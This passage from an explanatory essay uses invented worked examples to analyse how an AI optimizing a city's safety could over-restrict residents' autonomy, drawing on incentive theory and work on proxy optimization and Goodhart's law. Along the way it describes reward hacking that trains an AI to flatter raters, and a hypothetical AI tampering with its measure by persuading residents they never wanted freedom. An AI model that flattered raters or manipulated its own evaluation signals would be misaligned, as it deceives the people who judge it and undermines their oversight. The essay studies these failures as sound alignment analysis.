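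The EPA insists that it still considers health, including deaths, when it leaves out the dollar figure. Its critics doubt that this will work in practice. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the environmental law scholar Richard Revesz argues that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally skeptical of regulation, also expects health to become less prominent in the agency's decisions, according to its article *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. Opponents of regulation make a similar complaint about costs. Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, says that agencies ignore or fail to quantify the costs of most individual rules.

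All of these people expect the unquantified side to lose, but none of them has measured by how much. Prevented deaths are the standard example of a countable good, yet even they became unquantified once an agency decided that its estimates were too uncertain. So crowding out produces overprotection only where protection is quantified and autonomy isn't, which is the case in the city unless someone decides otherwise.

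A paragraph about what climbing means to people can sway an official who reads it in a long report, and an AI that reasons in ordinary language could also take it into account. A program that maximizes a formula gives zero weight to anything without a term in the formula, so it matters a good deal which kind of AI the city uses.

### Weights learned from noisy readings

Instead of setting the weights themselves, the city's designers could give the AI a long list of past policies, along with people's overall judgments of how good each one was, and have it infer how much protection and autonomy counted in those judgments. This method goes wrong if the measurements of autonomy are noisy, although it spares people from having to state what autonomy is worth.

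The following example and its numbers are invented. As before, S is the protection a policy provides and A is its effect on autonomy.

- The true value of a policy is S + A, so the correct weights are 1 and 1.
- In past policies, A = −0.5S + u. Each unit of protection typically cost half a unit of autonomy, and u covers whatever made a particular policy harsher or gentler than that. It is independent of S, with an average of zero and a variance of 1.
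- The AI sees S exactly. For autonomy it has a reading, which is A plus random noise with a variance of 1.
- People's overall judgments are perfectly accurate. They equal S + A.

The AI uses regression, a statistical method that finds the weights which best predict the judgments. If it knew only S, its best guess at A would be −0.5S. The reading will usually differ from this guess, partly because of u, which is real, and partly because of noise. The two vary equally, so on average half of the difference is real, and the best estimate of A is

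−0.5S + 0.5 × (reading + 0.5S) = −0.25S + 0.5 × reading

Adding S gives the AI's prediction of the overall judgment:

score = 0.75S + 0.5 × reading

Autonomy now has half the weight it should have. Statisticians call this attenuation. The weight on protection has dropped too, because the regression charges to S part of the autonomy that protection usually costs, but it has dropped by less. Here is how the AI scores three policies, on average over the noise:

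| Policy | S | A | True value | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the old pattern | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harsher than the pattern | +1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.15 |
| Gentler than the pattern | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.75 |

The AI approves the harsh policy, which people would be better off without. It also undervalues the gentle one. In general, the average score is too high by half the amount by which the policy is harsher than the pattern.

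Testing the AI on past policies wouldn't reveal this bias. Harsh and gentle policies were equally common, so the errors average out, and no other pair of weights would have predicted the old judgments better. The score of 0.15 is even correct on average for past policies with S = 1 and a reading of −1.2. Some of them only looked harsh because of noise, so the average loss across the whole group was 0.85. The bias appears when the AI uses its score to design new policies, because the search leaves that familiar mix and keeps arriving at policies that really do reduce autonomy by 1.2. The AI still discounts their readings as if some of the harshness were noise, when all of it is real.

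Measuring each past policy more carefully would help, but giving the AI more of them wouldn't, since even a million would lead to the same weights. If the city averaged three independent readings of each policy, the weights would rise to 0.875 and 0.75, and the harsh policy would score −0.025, just low enough for the AI to reject it. Repeated readings would also show how large the noise is, so the designers could correct for it and recover weights of 1 and 1.

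Suppose instead that the readings had no noise but residents always reported exactly half of their loss. The regression would then give autonomy a weight of 2, and every score would be right. Random noise is harmful here but a consistent error is not, which is the reverse of the rounding example.

The same calculation applies to protection. If the city measured autonomy exactly and protection badly, the AI would learn to give protection too little weight. Prevented deaths are also estimates, so in a real city both weights would probably shrink. The example supports the claim that the AI will overprotect people only if autonomy is measured with more noise than protection, as measurement asymmetry implies.

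The assumption that people's judgments are accurate was also optimistic. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings how to score an AI's answers. If the raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing falsehood, the reward model gives too much weight to pleasing people, and an AI trained on it learns to flatter. Similarly, people judging the city's past policies might remember the falling death rate and forget the climbs that nobody made. Correcting for noisy readings would then still produce the wrong weights, because the judgments themselves were skewed.

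### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have their own explanation of how measurement affects priorities, based on workers' incentives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In its main example, a school can test basic skills but can't easily test curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores may lead a teacher to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

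In the version with two tasks, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂) but can't see the effort. It sees only a noisy signal of the first task, x = t₁ + noise, and pays a wage of α₁x + β. So β is the fixed salary and α₁ is the strength of the incentive. If the employer has no signal at all for the second task, and the worker still does some of it, the best incentive for the first is

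α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the noise.

The numerator contains the main idea, that the employer should subtract the value of the unmeasured work displaced from the benefit of the measured work. For each extra unit of effort on the first task, the worker withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from the second. The denominator accounts for risk, since a bonus based on a noisy signal makes the wage unpredictable and a cautious worker wants compensation for that.

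Say the city hires a parks manager who has to prevent accidents, which the city can count, and keep interesting places open, which it can't. Each unit of effort on either is worth 1. To keep risk out of it, let r be zero, and let the manager's personal cost be

C = ½(t₁² + t₂² + t₁t₂) − 2(t₁ + t₂)

The last term means that the manager enjoys a certain amount of both kinds of work. These numbers are invented too.

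| Bonus per unit of accident prevention | Effort on preventing accidents | Effort on keeping places open | Total value to city and manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 5.33 |

If preventing accidents were the manager's only task, the city should pay the full bonus of 1. With two tasks, the full bonus is no better than none, and the formula correctly gives 0.5 as the best bonus. If keeping places open were worth 3 per unit, the formula would give −0.5, meaning the city should charge the manager for preventing accidents. When the tasks help each other, the bonus should be above 1 instead of below it. For example, a manager who walks the paths looking for hazards also learns which paths people love. If this made C₁₂ equal to −0.5, the best bonus would be 1.5.

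Holmstrom and Milgrom used this model mainly to explain why sensible employers weaken the incentive on a task they can measure. Employers do this because a strong incentive would lead workers to neglect whatever nobody measures, which is the part of the model people often cite. In an extreme case, a builder renovating a house does worthless work without care and courtesy, which no contract can specify. The best contract then has no bonus at all, not even for finishing on time, and they suggest that this is why home renovation contracts so rarely include one.

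This advice depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that the worker will do some of the unmeasured task without pay. The teacher cares a little about curiosity, and the builder doesn't mind being courteous. Weakening the bonus works because it gives these motives more influence over what the worker does. A worker without such motives would respond by doing less of everything.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this advice to AI, with the reward function (the formula that scores the AI's behaviour) in place of the wage. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for being considerate to other drivers. They suggest that the designer may therefore have to reward speed less than seems ideal, and may sometimes be right to leave out an easily measured reward altogether. They also point out that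 human workers already have their own interests, whereas an AI's goal is set by its designer.

That difference matters a lot here. Imagine that the city's AI is choosing between two plans, and that the two goods deserve equal weight:

- The strict plan provides 10 units of protection and costs 20 of autonomy, so its true value is −10.
- The mild plan provides 8 units of protection and costs 1 of autonomy, so its true value is +7.

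If the AI's objective contains only protection, the strict plan wins 10 to 8. Cutting the weight on protection to a tenth changes the scores to 1 and 0.8, so the strict plan still wins. Cutting the weight to zero produces a tie and leaves the AI with no reason to prefer any outcome for anyone. Changing this weight never makes the AI take autonomy into account, so the advice fails completely.

Suppose training has also given the AI a slight concern for autonomy, with a weight of 0.1. With full weight on protection, the strict plan scores higher, by 8 to 7.9. With half weight on protection, the mild plan scores higher, by 3.9 to 3. So the economists' advice works for an AI if something other than the measured reward makes it care at least slightly about autonomy.

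Wang and Huang express this as a formula. Let w be the true importance of a good, r its weight in the evaluation that trains the AI (no longer the dislike of risk), and λ the extent to which the evaluation, rather than values the AI has internalized, drives its behaviour. A measured good then has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unmeasured good only (1 − λ)w. If λ is 1, the unmeasured good has no weight. From this they prove that AI systems will put too little effort into whatever their evaluations don't cover, whichever training method the designers use. The proof is correct but less impressive than it sounds, because they have already assumed that evaluation adds weight only to measured goods. The theorem also doesn't establish how large λ is in a real system, which is an empirical question.

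Human workers are partly motivated by things outside their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a worker whose contract pays her only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. The question for the city is whether its AI will take people's freedom into account, as the worker does the vase, even though nobody included it in the AI's objective.

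In one respect an AI should be easier to direct than a person. When tasks don't affect each other, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the incentive on each task is

α = B₁ / (1 + rC₁₁σ₁²)

where r is the dislike of risk again. The noisier the measure, the weaker the incentive should be, which is another way for bad measurement to become low weight. But the reason is entirely the worker's dislike of an unpredictable wage. An AI has no rent to pay. If r is zero, the noise drops out of the formula, and the designers can reward even a poorly measured good at its full value.

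They might still hesitate, because an AI could tamper with the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when a worker can manipulate the signal, an employer may have to weaken the incentive just as much as when the signal is noisy. An AI that is heavily rewarded when residents *report* feeling free could open the footpaths, but it could also persuade the residents that they never wanted to walk there.

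Holmstrom and Milgrom have two other remedies, neither of which relies on unpaid motives. One is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong incentive on the first set can't draw effort away from the second. This would be hard in the city, because closing a path affects both safety and freedom. The other is to forbid certain activities when it is too difficult to reward the right amount of them. The city could let its AI rebuild junctions and light streets but forbid it to close anything without a vote. Such a ban works even on an AI whose only goal is to reduce deaths, as long as the AI can't get around it.

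The original model also applies without adjustment to the people who build the AI, since they have careers and dislike risk. If the city pays a contractor according to how far deaths fall, the contractor has an incentive to give protection a high weight and to spend little time on a better measure of autonomy. A fixed fee would remove that incentive. The contractor's staff would then probably still give autonomy some weight because they value being free to go for walks, whereas an AI with only a death count in its objective would give it none.

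## When a small error in the weights causes a large loss

The city's AI could undervalue autonomy slightly or ignore it completely. The regression on noisy readings gave autonomy two thirds as much weight as protection, whereas a program that maximizes only prevented deaths gives it none. The mathematics of the two cases is quite different, even though a strong optimizer might turn either error into a disaster, and the best-known theorem is about the case where autonomy gets no weight.

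### An objective without autonomy

That theorem comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They imagine a human who cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. Their model makes these assumptions:

- More of any attribute makes the world better for the human.
- All the attributes draw on one limited budget, so eventually the robot can increase one only by reducing another.
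- Each attribute has a floor that it can't fall below.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes and ignores the rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed budget on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot wouldn't have finished optimizing.

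Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy. Ad revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The budget limits the sum of the squares of the four attributes to 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The robot ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and zero of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their plot of the process, the true total rises at first, levels off and then falls.

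An AI with only prevented deaths in its objective would treat autonomy in the same way, and keep removing it as long as doing so prevented more deaths. The assumption about the budget matters here because some freedoms, such as choosing the colour of your front door, don't seem to compete with safety, and the AI would have no reason to take those away. But a powerful search can find connections that people wouldn't think of, such as the one Williamson's humanoids found between novels and unhappiness.

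A world can lack something and still be good overall, so the theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. To show that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It concerns the set of states that fit the budget and reach a given level of utility (their word for how good a state is for the human). The condition requires that, from any state in this set, a big enough change in any direction either breaks the budget or lowers utility below that level. If this is true for every level, optimizing an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any level you name, provided that some missing attribute has a low enough floor. Diminishing returns are the main way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by how much of the budget that uses. Roughly, compactness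 holds if the sensitivity of every attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. To illustrate why it is too weak, he describes a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, and maximizing it gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0.

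| Starting point | Utility at the start | Utility after maximizing happiness | Best possible utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 |

Compactness holds in both rows, but in the second row people end up slightly better off than they started. The theorem shows only that they would be worse off if beauty could fall much further than it can.

The second complaint is that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we squeeze the utilities in the example into the range from 0 to 1, using an S-shaped curve that keeps every state in the same order, the robot acts exactly as before. People who started at x = 3, y = 3 still end up in a state they rank lower. But compactness no longer holds, so it can't explain the failure.

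Neth replaces it with two conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best achievable state, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one missing feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

Minimal Balance and the theorem about floors together imply that maximizing the proxy won't produce the best achievable state. Actual Balance is stronger and implies that people will end up worse off than they are now. It holds in the first row of the table but not in the second.

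Minimal Balance is very plausible for autonomy, because hardly anyone thinks the best possible city would leave its residents no autonomy. Actual Balance requires that the city as it is today be better than any city without autonomy, however safe. Most people in a peaceful city would surely agree, though some in a besieged city might not. Neither condition specifies timing, as Neth admits. His results describe where the optimization ends up, so the city could improve for years first.

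All of these results are about an objective that leaves autonomy out, so they don't apply to an AI that includes autonomy but gives it slightly too little weight. The proof about floors works because lowering a missing attribute doesn't reduce the robot's own score. Once autonomy has even a small positive weight, taking it away lowers the AI's score, and the AI will stop when that loss outweighs the extra protection. Neth calls a proxy that omits features a subset proxy, and mentions a different kind that has all the right features but the wrong weights.

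### A weight that is slightly too low

For an AI with the right features and the wrong weights, there is a simple limit on the damage. Let f(p) be the list of features of a plan p, for example its protection and autonomy. Let w be the list of correct weights and w′ the AI's weights. The notation w·f means that we multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Let p* be the plan that is best by the correct weights, and p′ the plan that the AI chooses. The loss is the difference in true value:

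loss = w·f(p*) − w·f(p′)

Adding and subtracting the AI's own scores for the two plans turns this into

loss = (w − w′)·(f(p*) − f(p′)) + [w′·f(p*) − w′·f(p′)]

The part in square brackets can't be positive, because the AI chose p′ as the plan with the highest score. If we drop it, the remaining part is at most the product of two lengths:

loss ≤ |w − w′| × |f(p*) − f(p′)|

The loss is at most the size of the error in the weights times the distance between the two outcomes. Only the ratio of the weights affects what the AI chooses, so we should scale w and w′ to the same total before comparing them. An error that doesn't change the choice causes no loss, and a small error can cause a large loss only if it changes the outcome a lot.

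In the first example it doesn't. Suppose that true value has diminishing returns, as ln S + ln A, and that the city has one unit of resources to divide, so S + A = 1. The best division is half and half. If the AI maximizes 0.55 ln S + 0.45 ln A instead, each good receives a share equal to its weight, so residents get 0.55 of protection and 0.45 of autonomy. Here is what this and some larger errors cost:

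| Weight on protection | Weight on autonomy, and autonomy left | Loss of value | Equivalent cut in protection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.23 | 96% |

In the first row, people have lost a tenth of their autonomy but gained a tenth more protection, and near the best division the two almost cancel. The bound on the loss here is 0.02, twice the actual loss. For small errors, doubling the error quadruples the loss. The regression on noisy readings produced weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, so on this frontier its bias would be about as bad as losing 4% of protection. The loss begins to resemble the disaster of leaving autonomy out only when autonomy has very little weight.

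Neth suggests comparing a loss of this kind with what one would have to give up to learn the true utility function. By that standard, a city with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 shouldn't give up more than 1% of its protection to get a perfect measure of autonomy.

The second example is about the AI's power. Suppose value is S + A, and the achievable outcomes form a quarter circle, S² + A² = R². The radius R represents how much the AI can do, and the frontier curves because each further unit of protection requires giving up more autonomy than the last. With correct weights, the AI picks equal amounts of S and A. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it picks S = 0.774R and A = 0.633R.

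| Radius | Best possible value | Value with the wrong weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.407 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 141.4 | 140.7 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 14,072 | 70 |

The loss is about 0.5% at every radius. So the argument's third link holds in absolute terms, because stronger optimization makes the loss larger, but the loss doesn't grow as a share of what people could have had. A loss of 70 is half of what people could have had when the radius was 100, so someone who cares about absolute amounts might still call it a tragedy. But the residents would much rather have the powerful AI with slightly wrong weights than the weak AI with perfect ones.

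In this example, a unit of protection is worth one unit of autonomy, but the AI will give up as much as 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, units of autonomy for it. It makes the same choice as a perfect AI on every trade that requires giving up less than 1 unit of autonomy per unit of protection, or more than 1.22. It errs only on the trades in between, and each of those wastes at most 0.22 units of autonomy per unit of protection. On the quarter circle, each additional unit of protection requires giving up steadily more autonomy, so the AI soon passes through this range and stops.

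On a flat frontier, where each extra unit of protection requires giving up the same amount of autonomy, a small difference in the weights can move the outcome from one end to the other. Suppose that amount is 1.1 units, and the city starts with 110 units of autonomy and no protection. None of the available trades is worth making, but the AI's weights lead it to make them all, and the city ends with 100 units of protection and no autonomy. The residents lose 10 out of 110, or 9%, and would have been better off without the AI. If its weights had been 0.52 and 0.48, it would have given up at most 1.08 units of autonomy per unit of protection, and so would have made no trades.

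Even here the loss is only 9%, because a small error in the weights can cause only a limited loss when S and A are never negative. Scaled to the same total as the correct weights of 1 and 1, the AI's weights are 1.1 and 0.9, so its score for any plan is between 90% and 110% of the true value. The plan it chooses must then be worth at least 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the best one, whatever the shape of the frontier and however powerful the AI is. This guarantee no longer holds if life under constant supervision can be worse than having no autonomy, so that A can be negative. A large good and a large evil might then nearly cancel, and a 10% error in one of them could exceed what remains.

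Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found both patterns in simulations. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for what it does, in small artificial worlds such as grids, trees and random networks of states. For each true reward, they made a series of proxies by mixing in more and more of a second, random reward. As they increased the optimization pressure, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

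Their explanation is geometric. In these worlds, the behaviours available to the AI form a solid with flat faces and corners, and maximizing a reward takes the AI to a corner. Tilting the reward changes nothing until it passes a critical angle, when another corner becomes the best and the AI jumps to it. Some of the proxies were mostly random, so their figure of 19.3% isn't an estimate for small errors. It also counts every fall in the true reward, however slight. But the true reward didn't fall in about four fifths of the experiments, even though the proxies were often much worse than a weight of 0.45 in place of 0.5.

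### The wrong shape

In the third example, the AI's weights are more accurate, but the result is far worse. As in the first example, true value is ln S + ln A and S + A = 1. The AI now maximizes 0.51S + 0.49A. Each unit of resources scores 0.51 if it goes to protection and 0.49 if it goes to autonomy, so the AI puts everything into protection. Autonomy falls to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the loss has no limit.

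The bound doesn't help here because it assumes that the AI has the right features. The features should be ln S and ln A, but the AI uses S and A. It therefore gets the shape of the welfare function wrong and values each unit of autonomy equally, however little is left.

An infinite loss is partly an artefact of logarithms, so it's worth repeating the comparison using square roots instead, which have diminishing returns but never go below zero.

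| True value | AI's objective | Autonomy left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln S + ln A | 0.55 ln S + 0.45 ln A | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| ln S + ln A | 0.51S + 0.49A | 0 | No limit |
| √S + √A | 0.55√S + 0.45√A | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| √S + √A | 0.51S + 0.49A | 0 | 29% |

With square roots, the error in shape causes about sixty times as much loss as the error in the weights, even though the weights in the last row are more accurate.

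In the last row, the weights still determine which extreme the AI chooses. If they were 0.49 and 0.51, it would give people complete autonomy and no protection. So an error of shape by itself leads to an extreme, but not necessarily to overprotection. A very slight bias from poor measurement is then enough to decide which extreme.

Linear objectives are common. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies prevented deaths by a fixed price and adds the result to everything else, and the regression on past policies also produced a linear score. Linearity is arguably right for deaths, since the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first, but it's much less plausible for autonomy. Someone with a hundred ways to spend a Sunday will barely notice losing one, but someone with only two will notice. A linear objective that adds up autonomy across the city also gives the same score to taking 1% of it from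 each of a hundred people as to taking all of it from one.

Ordinary data may not reveal the mistake. Suppose every policy the city has ever tried left autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, with protection making up the rest. A linear formula with equal weights gives all these policies the same score. Their true value varies by only 0.01, so the formula is never wrong by more than that, and nobody would notice the error in noisy readings. This is extremal Goodhart again, and it is a second way measurement asymmetry can cause harm, because it hides how quickly autonomy becomes more valuable as it runs out.

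An AI might miss a threshold as well as diminishing returns. Suppose that people can put up with restrictions until autonomy drops below 0.48, at which point they no longer feel that their lives are their own, and they lose an extra 1 unit of value. An AI that doesn't know about the threshold and uses the wrong weights of 0.55 and 0.45 will set autonomy at 0.45, as before. Because the wrong weights have now taken autonomy below the threshold, the loss is 1.01 instead of 0.01. If the AI knew about the threshold, it would stop at exactly 0.48, even with the same wrong weights, and the loss would be less than 0.002.

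A third possibility is that goods depend on each other. The right to climb at a crag is useless without a way to get there, and a bus to the crag is useless if the crag is closed. Suppose the two are worth 10 units of autonomy together and nothing separately. An AI that adds up freedoms separately might assign 5 to each, which gives the correct total. If cancelling the bus provides 7 units of protection, the AI calculates a net gain of 7 − 5 = 2. The true result is 7 − 10 = −3, because losing the bus also makes the right to climb useless.

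The features and shape of an AI's objective probably matter more than exactly how much weight it gives autonomy. If the features and shape are right, the weights can be off by a tenth without much harm. But if the shape is wrong, the AI can take away all of people's autonomy even when its weights are nearly perfect.

### When extreme outcomes are acceptable

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that an extreme outcome isn't always a mistake. He imagines a robot on a row of three squares. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability that its designers want it to spend its time on the left square, and a 49.9% probability that they want it on the right. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever.

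That looks like Goodhart's law at its worst, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points has settled everything. Armstrong replies that even someone who wants the robot on the right should accept this policy in advance, if they don't yet know which side will come out as more probable. The alternative is to alternate between the two sides, which wastes turns on the middle square. He concludes that people fear such outcomes because of further things they know about their own values, and he lists the conditions under which the fear would be exaggerated:

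- The AI maximizes an average of all the objectives that might be right, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking the most likely one and ignoring the others.
- The right objective is one of the candidates, and the learning process doesn't give it an unfairly low probability.
- The AI puts the candidates on a common scale, so that none of them dominates merely because its numbers are bigger.
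- If value has diminishing returns, the learning process includes them explicitly.

Armstrong thinks the second is the hardest to ensure, because learning processes tend to favour simple objectives and human values are complicated. It is also the one that measurement asymmetry undermines in the city's case. His defence of the robot assumes that either side could equally well have come out ahead. If autonomy always has the poor data, its defenders know in advance that they will lose and have no reason to agree to the policy.

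The third and fourth conditions interact. Suppose the AI is 90% confident in the linear objective 0.51S + 0.49A, gives only a 10% chance to ln S + ln A, which is the right one, and maximizes the weighted average. With one unit of resources to divide, it leaves people 0.48 of autonomy, so even a 10% chance that autonomy has diminishing returns is enough to protect it. With 1,000 units to divide, it leaves them only 5.5, because the linear scores grow a thousandfold with the resources while the logarithms hardly grow, so the logarithmic objective has little effect on the AI's choice. A reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out in the comments that objectives whose returns diminish slowly will dominate the average. The reply was to rescale the objectives. If the AI divides the linear objective by 1,000, it leaves people about 478 units of autonomy.

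In this case, more power turns a tolerable objective into a terrible one because the AI is unsure which shape is right and hasn't put the candidate shapes on a common scale. Adjusting the weights of 0.51 and 0.49 by a few hundredths wouldn't reliably fix this.

Armstrong says that when some of the conditions fail, the damage depends on the shape of the frontier. If it is rounded, a compromise achieves a good part of every candidate objective, and small errors have small effects. If it is flat, a compromise is just a mixture of the extremes, and a small error can push the outcome to one extreme. He illustrates the rounded case by adding a square worth 0.7 if the robot's designers prefer the left and 0.5 if they prefer the right. The new square is worth 0.6 on average, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot goes to the new one. In the city, the equivalent might be to install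 better anchors on the climbing routes, which would give people most of the protection of a closed crag and most of the freedom of an open one.

Armstrong expects flat frontiers mainly where values are directly opposed, not where they merely compete for resources. Safety and freedom mostly just compete for resources. The mayor can spend money on anchors or on bus routes, and neither defeats the purpose of the other. But when the city can only open or close a single route, protecting people and letting them choose are almost completely opposed, and the frontier for that decision has two points.

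### How fragile value is

The idea that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures predates these models. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, who wrote that "a single blow and all value shatters." The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what could justify the idea in his essay *An even deeper atheism*.

The closest thing he finds to a formal argument is extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong objective agrees with the true one only within some range. Once a powerful search gets beyond that range, an outcome being the best by the wrong objective would be no evidence of its true value. Its expected value would then be about the same as that of an outcome picked at random, which is almost nothing if you think, as Yudkowsky does, that a random arrangement of matter is worthless.

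Carlsmith says this isn't airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. The city examples give a partial answer. If two objectives have the same features in the same form, and neither protection nor autonomy can be negative, weights that differ by a tenth never cause a breakdown, and the AI always gets at least 82% of the best value, however widely it searches. The agreement breaks down when one objective lacks a feature or has the wrong form.

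Yudkowsky's examples fit this pattern. He asks what would happen if an AI had all our values except boredom, and suggests that it would replay one excellent experience forever. Boredom is a kind of diminishing return, so this is an error of shape. His other two examples each omit a feature entirely. In one, people live in simulations because the AI doesn't value contact with reality. In the other, there is no consciousness. Carlsmith reports an objection from the writer Katja Grace that these are rather specific ways of being "slightly different". None of them involves a small error in a weight, such as counting boredom for 45% when it should count for 50%.

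Yudkowsky also claims more generally that if you had an exact thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began changing it at random, the value of the result would fall rapidly. The size of the loss would depend on which bytes changed. Changing the last digits of a weight would do little, but changing the bytes that specify what the weight applies to could do much more.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a theorem that seems to support the pessimists. They consider a very capable AI with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. A robot that acts at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal may rearrange the world. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two baselines. To stay above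 the threshold, v, the objective must contain at least this much information about what people want:

information ≥ (1/q) × D

Here q is the greatest chance that a capable AI would have of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. D measures how far the threshold v is above ε, which is roughly the value of pursuing a random goal. For an AI that runs an electricity grid's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes of data. They suggest that the designers would need millions or billions of these descriptions, since most of the outcomes would turn out to be unattainable, and no designer could supply that many.

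The bound can be much lower. If v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and q is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the objective needs about 4 million bits, roughly the text of a novel. The enormous figure for the grid comes from assuming that safe outcomes are far rarer than one in a million.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so you can't infer anything about the others from how good one is. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes, but the clusters are still independent of each other. In the city's formula, S + wA, by contrast, the single number w fixes the value of every plan, and specifying w from a hundred possibilities takes only about seven bits of information. So the theorem isn't evidence that a slightly wrong w is dangerous.

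What people want from autonomy presumably can't be captured by a single number. It has many parts, some of which depend on each other, and nobody has written them all down. The more numerous and independent the parts are, the more likely an AI's objective is to omit one. The theorems about missing features then apply to that part, even if "autonomy" as a whole has a large weight. For example, an objective might give large weights to free movement and free speech but have no term for the freedom to take a stupid risk.

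Carlsmith also objects that the pessimists' argument applies to people. By the same reasoning, two humans whose values differ slightly should expect to find each other's ideal futures worthless, and he says he doesn't believe this of most people. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and separate near the edge. The systems agree about theft and charity because people built them all to fit the same ordinary cases, but they disagree wildly about what a perfect universe would contain.

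People disagree by more than a tenth about how much freedom a saved life is worth, yet they manage to live under governments that others voted for. This is evidence that differences in weight are survivable, but only mild evidence, because, as Carlsmith points out, human societies also rely on checks and balances that keep anyone from optimizing the world for their own values. For example, no mayor has ever been able to close every dangerous place in a city at once and keep it closed.

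## How searching many plans selects errors about autonomy

Suppose the city's designers have solved the earlier problems, so the AI's objective includes autonomy in the right form and with the right weight. The AI still has to estimate how much protection and autonomy each plan would produce, and its estimates contain errors. It carries out only the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably too high, even if errors in both directions are equally common and cancel out over many plans.

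### The optimizer's curse

Economists know this effect from auctions. *Goodhart's Curse*, an online article by Yudkowsky on Arbital, gives the example of an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bidder guesses the value, with an error of about $2 in either direction, and bids that amount. The winner probably guessed too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate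 on average. Smith and Winkler suspect that such disappointments are one reason decision makers become skeptical of analysts.

Now let the city's AI compare 1,000 plans that are all equally good. One unit of protection is worth one unit of autonomy, and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for protection and 1.0 for autonomy. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is

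√(0.1² + 1.0²) = 1.005

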